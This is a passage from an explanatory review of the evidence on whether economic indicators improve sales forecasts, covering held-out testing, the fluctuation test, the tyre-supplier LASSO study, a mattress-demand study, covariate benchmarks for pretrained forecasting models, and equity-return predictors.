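Their first point is about power, the chance of detecting a real effect. A test that scores only the last part of the record discards information. An effect that would give a t-ratio of 3 on 60 months would give only about 1.9 on 24 of them, so weak results on unseen months may mean only that there were too few of them. In the journal version, Inoue and Kilian (2005) go further and argue that data mining is not a plausible explanation for the usual pattern, in which indicators pass tests on the full record and fail on held-out months.

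They also argue that held-out months offer no special protection when a researcher is searching through indicators, because the researcher can see how each one scored and try another, as happened in the cleaning-products study.

Both points are right within limits, and the sample-size calculation above supports the one about power. But Inoue and Kilian were testing whether a predictive link exists at all, and they note that choosing the better forecasting model is a different problem. A company has no use for a real link so weak that the error in estimating it outweighs the gain in accuracy. Their proofs also assume stationary series, so they don't cover the drifting ones that cause most of the problems in sales forecasting. Applying their corrected thresholds also requires a full count of the candidates.

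*Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) gives the other main reply, that tests on later data help guard against both overfitting and links that change over time, although Rossi accepts that researchers can mine held-out months too. A sensible compromise is to judge whether a link exists from the whole record, using a threshold that allows for persistence and search, and to judge how much it improves the forecasts from the rolling-origin errors.

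### Gains that come and go

An average over all test months can hide the fact that an indicator has stopped improving forecasts. Rossi gives the example of oil prices, which were an important predictor of share prices in the 1970s and then lost their importance. Rossi also reports that the indicators that would have helped forecast the 2007–09 recession differed from those that help in normal times.

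Suppose an index lowers the error by 3 units a month for 24 months and then raises it by 3 units a month for the next 24. The average gain is zero, and so is the Diebold-Mariano statistic. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, follow the comparison through time instead. Their fluctuation test works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a window of m months, for example half of the test months.
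2. Average the differences dₜ within the window, multiply by √m and divide by the standard deviation estimated from all the test months.
3. Move the window forward a month at a time and plot the results.
4. Conclude that the two forecasts differed at some point if the line crosses a threshold. The threshold is higher than the usual 2 because the line has many chances to cross it.

If the monthly differences in the example also scatter around +3 and −3 with a standard deviation of 3, the overall standard deviation is about 4.2. The line then runs from about +3.5 to about −3.5, ignoring autocorrelation. The forecaster learns that the index used to help but should now be dropped. Giacomini and Rossi also propose a One-Time Reversal test to detect a single switch in which forecast is better. Krueger's program for the fluctuation test lets users set the window anywhere from 10% to 90% of the test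 months. Twelve test months are too few for any of these settings to be informative.

Testing whether the index's coefficient has changed is no substitute for testing its forecasts, because Rossi shows that such a change is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance. In the example used for Ashley's condition, knowing the index lowered the mean squared error by β² × var(x) = 4 × 25 = 100. If the index's standard deviation falls from 5 points to 1, that reduction shrinks to 4 even though β stays at 2.

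Each month, before the sales figure arrives, the company can record one forecast that uses the indicator and one that uses only past sales. Within a few years it has a test that nobody could have tuned, on data that nobody had revised. This is the main reason to keep testing an indicator after adopting it. The test takes little work, since the forecast from past sales runs automatically.

A rule for dropping the indicator has to allow for noise, though. With a true gain of 0.7 and monthly differences with a standard deviation of 3, the average gain would be negative about 21% of the time over twelve months and about 13% over 24 months. A company that drops indicators after one bad year will therefore discard some good indicators. It makes more sense to look for a cause after a bad year, such as a lost customer group or a new survey method, and to drop the indicator at once only if the cause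 looks permanent.

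## How much have external indicators improved forecasts in practice?

Economic indicators have improved sales forecasts modestly, and mainly at horizons of a few months. In the tyre-supplier study, Sagaert and colleagues report a gain of 18.8% over the company's own method, but the gain over a good forecast from past sales was only about 1%. Inputs whose future values a company already knows, such as its own promotions, have helped more, improving forecasts by roughly 10% on average across 30 forecasting tasks. Surveys from 1987 and 2001 found that 38% and 44% of industrial firms, respectively, used leading indicators, but didn't cover whether the firms put them into a statistical model.

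### Four tyre series and 67,851 indicators

Sagaert and colleagues studied a company that supplies raw material to tyre makers. It had four monthly sales series, for car tyres and truck tyres in the United States and in Europe. There was good reason to expect economic indicators to move before sales, because when the economy picks up, trucks carry more goods, wear out their tyres and need new ones some time later.

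Sagaert and colleagues tested forecasts one to twelve months ahead in a rolling-origin evaluation. The first training period was 66 months, from January 2007 to June 2012. The candidate indicators were 67,851 monthly series from FRED. Counting lags, a forecast one month ahead had more than 12,000 candidate inputs for every month of sales in the first training period.

They used LASSO, which picks the coefficients that minimize

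Σ(sales − fitted sales)² + λ × Σ|coefficient|

A larger λ sets more coefficients to zero. To choose λ, they split the training months into ten parts and, for each part in turn, fitted the model on the other nine and measured its error on that part. They then used a somewhat larger λ than the one with the lowest error, to guard against overfitting. They fitted a new model for every origin and horizon, so the months used to test the forecasts were never used to select the inputs, unlike in the cleaning-products study's forward selection. The models kept about 15 inputs for forecasts one month ahead and 10 for twelve months ahead.

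The table averages their MAPE figures over groups of three horizons.

| Forecast | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's method (Holt-Winters) | 12.8 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 18.6 |
| Last value | 17.2 | 17.5 | 15.0 | 19.2 | 17.2 |
| Exponential smoothing, form chosen by a program | 15.1 | 15.3 | 13.4 | 17.5 | 15.3 |
| Single most correlated indicator | 16.7 | 16.6 | 17.9 | 30.0 | 20.3 |
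| Forward selection from 20 indicators | 16.4 | 17.7 | 22.0 | 28.2 | 21.1 |
| LASSO, all 67,851 indicators | 13.5 | 13.8 | 16.1 | 18.9 | 15.6 |
| LASSO, manager's list | 13.1 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 15.1 |
| LASSO, manager's list, future values known | 12.6 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 16.7 | 13.8 |

The headline gain of 18.8% is the fall in forecast error from 18.6 to 15.1. The exponential smoothing model that the program chose achieves a 17.7% gain without any indicators, so the indicators account for only the last 0.2 points of the fall. The company's supply chain manager thought the full gain was large enough to justify moving machines between plants, but free software could have achieved nearly all of it using only past sales.

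The gain depends heavily on the forecast horizon. At four to six months, the LASSO model's error was 12% below that of exponential smoothing. This improvement is useful because the company's raw materials take four to six months to arrive. In the first three months, the company's own method was slightly better than the LASSO model. At ten to twelve months, the LASSO model was 18% worse than exponential smoothing and also worse than repeating the last month's sales.

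A company could have used Holt-Winters for the first three months and exponential smoothing after that, which gives an average error of 14.8. Switching to the LASSO model for months four to nine lowers this to 14.3. Both figures use hindsight about when to switch, but they suggest that the indicators reduced the error by about 3% for a company that already used its past sales well.

The results at long horizons are probably weak because few series lead sales by a year. When Sagaert and colleagues gave the model the indicators' actual future values, the error at ten to twelve months fell from 20.8 to 16.7. Even then, the overall error was only 10% below that of exponential smoothing, so perfect forecasts of these indicators would have given this model a limited advantage.

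Two of the simpler ways of using indicators, regression on the single most correlated one and forward selection, were less accurate than repeating the last value. Forward selection had won all twelve comparisons in the cleaning-products study, but here it had to choose its indicators without seeing the test months.

### What the manager's list added

The shorter list came from an interview with the supply chain manager, who went through recent industry reports, named the factors that could affect sales and explained why. Sagaert and colleagues turned these factors into keywords and kept the 1,082 indicators that matched. This lowered the error from 15.6 to 15.1. Without the list, the search would have been slightly less accurate than exponential smoothing.

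Döring and colleagues found the opposite, that the indicators they chose by their own judgement gave the worst forecasts. The difference is probably that they put all 18 of those indicators into the model, while Sagaert and colleagues used the manager's list only to narrow the field and let LASSO discard most of what remained. Sagaert and colleagues don't say when they interviewed the manager, though, and if it was after the test months, knowledge of how sales turned out could have influenced the list.

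Some indicators appeared in the models at every origin and horizon, including employment at car dealers, car registrations and the consumer price of solid fuels. Car registrations, with a lead of one to four months, make sense as a predictor of tyre demand, but solid fuel prices have no obvious connection to it. Sagaert and colleagues take the consistency as a sign that these indicators carry important information, but successive training periods differed by only one month, so a coincidental correlation would also have persisted from one to the next. Every training period also contained the slump of late 2008, which shows up in many economic series.

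Another weakness is that the study treats each month's indicator readings as known by the end of that month, although official statistics usually arrive weeks later. The test was also so small that one series, which was unusually easy to forecast seven months ahead, noticeably improved the scores of both exponential smoothing and LASSO at that horizon. A difference of 0.2 points in the overall average could therefore easily be due to chance. The gain at four to six months is more convincing because it is larger and appears at all three horizons.

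The winning model also contained no past sales, only seasonal terms and indicators. Adding past sales raised the overall error to 15.7. Sagaert and colleagues don't report an average of the LASSO and exponential smoothing forecasts. It would have been worth trying, since the flu searches helped most when combined with lagged official data.

### Mattresses and the birth rate

A smaller study of weekly sales had mixed results. McGorty and Yang (2025) tested indicators for the mattress maker Tempur Sealy in their MIT master's project, *Use of Forward Indicators to Support Demand Planning for Tempur-Sealy International*. They grouped the company's products and sales channels by demand pattern and took the largest from each group, giving three cases. Two came from an established brand with 260 weeks of sales data, and one came from a newer brand with 90.

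Their baseline was an LSTM, a neural network that retains information from earlier weeks. It forecast the next week's sales from recent sales, promotions and seasonal terms. They then ranked lagged indicators by how much information each gave about sales, allowing for non-linear relationships and penalizing overlap between indicators. The candidates included web traffic, Google searches, consumer sentiment, and house sales and prices, at lags of up to nearly three years. For each case, they added the top ten indicators to the baseline one at a time, and then a combination.

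In two of the three cases, no version with indicators beat the baseline. In the third, most versions did, and the best three all used the consumer sentiment index, at lags of 12, 30 and 8 weeks. Lags that far apart suggest that sentiment and sales shared a slow movement. A weak baseline would also explain why so many indicators helped. McGorty and Yang note that the gain may depend on how good the baseline is. They compared the models only with this network, not with exponential smoothing or with sales in the same week a year earlier.

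The search also selected some odd lags, including the US birth rate 96 weeks earlier for one product and consumer prices 132 weeks earlier for another. The birth rate relationship could be a coincidence, because a dozen indicators with 150 lags each make 1,800 candidates and national birth rates change smoothly. It is still easy to invent a reason for it, since children move from a cot to a bed at around that age. McGorty and Yang warn that relationships at very long lags may be coincidental and advise using them only with support from domain knowledge or further validation.

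They also converted less frequent series into weekly ones by linear interpolation, so a mid-month value already contains part of the next month's reading. This could make an indicator look more predictive than it is at a lag of one or two weeks, but it shouldn't matter for sentiment at lags of 8 to 30 weeks.

### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

Karim, Zarrin and Lassen (2025), in *Leveraging Exogenous Regressors in Demand Forecasting*, used artificial series to study when extra inputs help. For models such as ARIMA, the benefit depended largely on how easy the inputs were to forecast. Even when the inputs' future values were known perfectly, using them sometimes failed to beat a forecast from the target's own past. On real data for hourly demand at bike-sharing stations, forecasting the inputs with a neural network and feeding the results into ARIMA beat a forecast from past demand alone.

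A test on American housing found much less. *FACTS-MAS* (2026) describes a forecasting system with separate components for different kinds of evidence, one of which uses mortgage rates, the central bank's policy rate, inflation and unemployment. All four are plausible influences on housing inventory, the number of homes for sale. Over six test periods, the adjustments this component proposed correlated only weakly with the actual changes in inventory.

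In the same paper's regressions, which cover 5,850 observations from many metropolitan areas, an apparent link lost statistical significance after corrections. The policy rate ten weeks earlier had a p-value of 0.042, which passes the usual 5% test. Correcting for the testing of four variables raised it to 0.17, and using standard errors that also allow for different areas moving together raised it to 0.71. The last adjustment matters because every area faces the same national policy rate, so the sample has far fewer than 5,850 independent observations. A search over lags still found apparently strong correlations with the levels of several economic series, which the paper attributes partly to shared trends.

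### Inputs known in advance

The most favourable large-scale evidence comes from pretrained forecasting models. Researchers train these once on a huge collection of time series, then apply them to new series without refitting. Most use only past values of the series being forecast, but some also accept external inputs, called covariates.

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 forecasting tasks, 42 of which have covariates that change over time. Each model's score is the percentage by which its error is lower than that of a baseline forecast that repeats the last season's values. The error measure covers a range of possible outcomes as well as the central forecast. Adding covariates raised the score from 40.9% to 47.0% for Amazon's model Chronos-2, and from 34.1% to 42.5% for a model called TabPFN-TS. Chronos-2's error therefore fell from 59.1% to 53.0% of the baseline's,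 or by about 10%, and TabPFN-TS's error fell by about 13%.

This is a fair comparison, since the benchmark is the same model without the covariates. But 30 of the 42 tasks include covariates that the benchmark treats as known in advance, such as promotions, holidays or weather forecasts. TabPFN-TS received only covariates of this kind, so all of its gain came from them. The other 12 tasks have only past values of the covariates, as is usual with an economic index. Three of those 12 involve macroeconomic data, and their targets are also economic series, such as employment and inflation. The rest cover wind power, COVID-19 and the number of transactions at a chain of shops.

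*$t_0$* reports results for another pretrained model, t0-alpha, separately for the two groups. Covariates raised the model's skill score from 36.7% to 43.0% on the 30 tasks with inputs known in advance, and from 32.9% to 35.6% on the 12 with past readings only. These gains cut the remaining error by 10% and 4%, respectively. The 4% figure is probably a better guide to what a good economic index might add, though few of the 12 tasks resemble a company's sales.

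Even inputs known in advance don't always help. For daily sales at Rossmann, a chain of drugstores, knowing the planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut the error by 43%. For weekly and monthly sales in M5, a large retail dataset, eight covariates on prices, calendar events and food-stamp days changed the error by less than 2%. A promotion can move one day's sales sharply, but its effect may largely average out over a month. Covariates made forecasts worse in 11 of the 30 tasks, by up to 15%.

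In the German electricity-price task, adding the grid operator's next-day forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output as inputs halved the error. Shifting these inputs by 16 hours roughly doubled it again, so most of the gain came from their timing. But randomly shuffling their hours still gave a better forecast than dropping them, because the shuffled inputs kept information about the general level. A sales forecaster who runs only a shuffling test should therefore expect a graded result rather than a clear pass or fail.

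### Noisy and irrelevant inputs

Several papers from 2026 measure how much errors in the inputs hurt modern models.

Hu and Ai (2026), in *Exogenous Dropout*, trained models to forecast electricity prices with covariates, then corrupted the covariates in testing by adding noise, shifting them in time or removing some. Under corruption, the errors of four leading models were 32% to 62% higher than those of a model that used no covariates. To keep the models from depending on any one covariate, Hu and Ai set whole covariates to zero at random during training. For one model, this cut the excess error with noisy inputs from 32% to 3%. With shifted or missing inputs, the same model went from about 25% worse than the covariate-free forecast to slightly better. The results also held for river reservoirs and weather data. A company that trains its own model on many products could use this method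 with little effort.

Pretrained models also become less accurate when future covariates are noisy. In *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026), a test on electricity demand, Chronos-2 had the lowest errors when the covariates were exact or slightly noisy, but TimesNet, an older type of neural network, overtook it as the noise grew. An ex post test can therefore rank the models in the wrong order.

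Chronos-2 is less affected by irrelevant inputs. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (2026) tested models on series of pure noise, where covariates from the same random source cannot improve the forecast. Adding such covariates left Chronos-2's error almost unchanged, while another model's error nearly doubled on one kind of noise. In one set of random walks, a forecast that had been about as accurate as repeating the last value had almost five times the error after unrelated covariates were added.

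However, Chronos-2's error on the noise series also stayed the same when the added series led the target. The model may make little use of past covariates, whether or not they are informative. *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS* (2026) also found considerable room for better use of covariates, even where their link with the target follows a simple pattern. Ignoring a useless index is safe, but a company can't conclude that an index is uninformative just because adding it didn't improve the forecast.

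### Share returns, a field with a longer record

Few sales studies follow an indicator for years after publication. The record is better in finance because researchers have proposed predictors of share returns for decades and the data are public. In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) re-tested 29 predictors from 26 papers published after 2008, and 17 older ones. They kept each predictor's original period and extended the data to the end of 2021.

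More than a third of the newer predictors were no longer significant even on the full record used to fit them. Of those still significant, half forecast poorly on later data. Only a few did reasonably well on both tests.

Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, an earlier version with data to 2020, list the results for each predictor. Their measure for later data is

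out-of-sample R² = 1 − (squared errors of the regression) / (squared errors of the past average)

so a negative value means that the average of past returns forecast better. Only 16 of the 54 listed tests, which include some predictors more than once, gave a positive value. One index of investor sentiment had a t-ratio of 2.66 on the full record and an out-of-sample R² of −1.2%. A few predictors passed clearly. A measure of company accruals, the part of reported profits not yet received as cash, had an out-of-sample R² of 16.7% for annual returns.

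Share returns are harder to predict than sales, because investors who spot a pattern trade on it and so weaken it. Customers who buy mattresses or tyres don't do this, so economic indicators may fail less often for sales. But the return data go back many decades, while the tyre supplier started with 66 months of data, and a short record makes coincidences harder to detect.

A predictor that fails to improve the central forecast can still help to forecast the range of possible outcomes. *Persistence-Robust Break Detection in Predictive CoVaR Regressions* (2024) notes that the historical average remains hard to beat as a forecast of average returns, but cites evidence that many of the same predictors help to forecast how good or bad returns could be. A sales indicator might likewise help a company predict when sales will be unusually uncertain and decide how much spare stock to hold. Sagaert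 and colleagues and McGorty and Yang scored only single-number forecasts, so their results don't show whether the indicators could do this.
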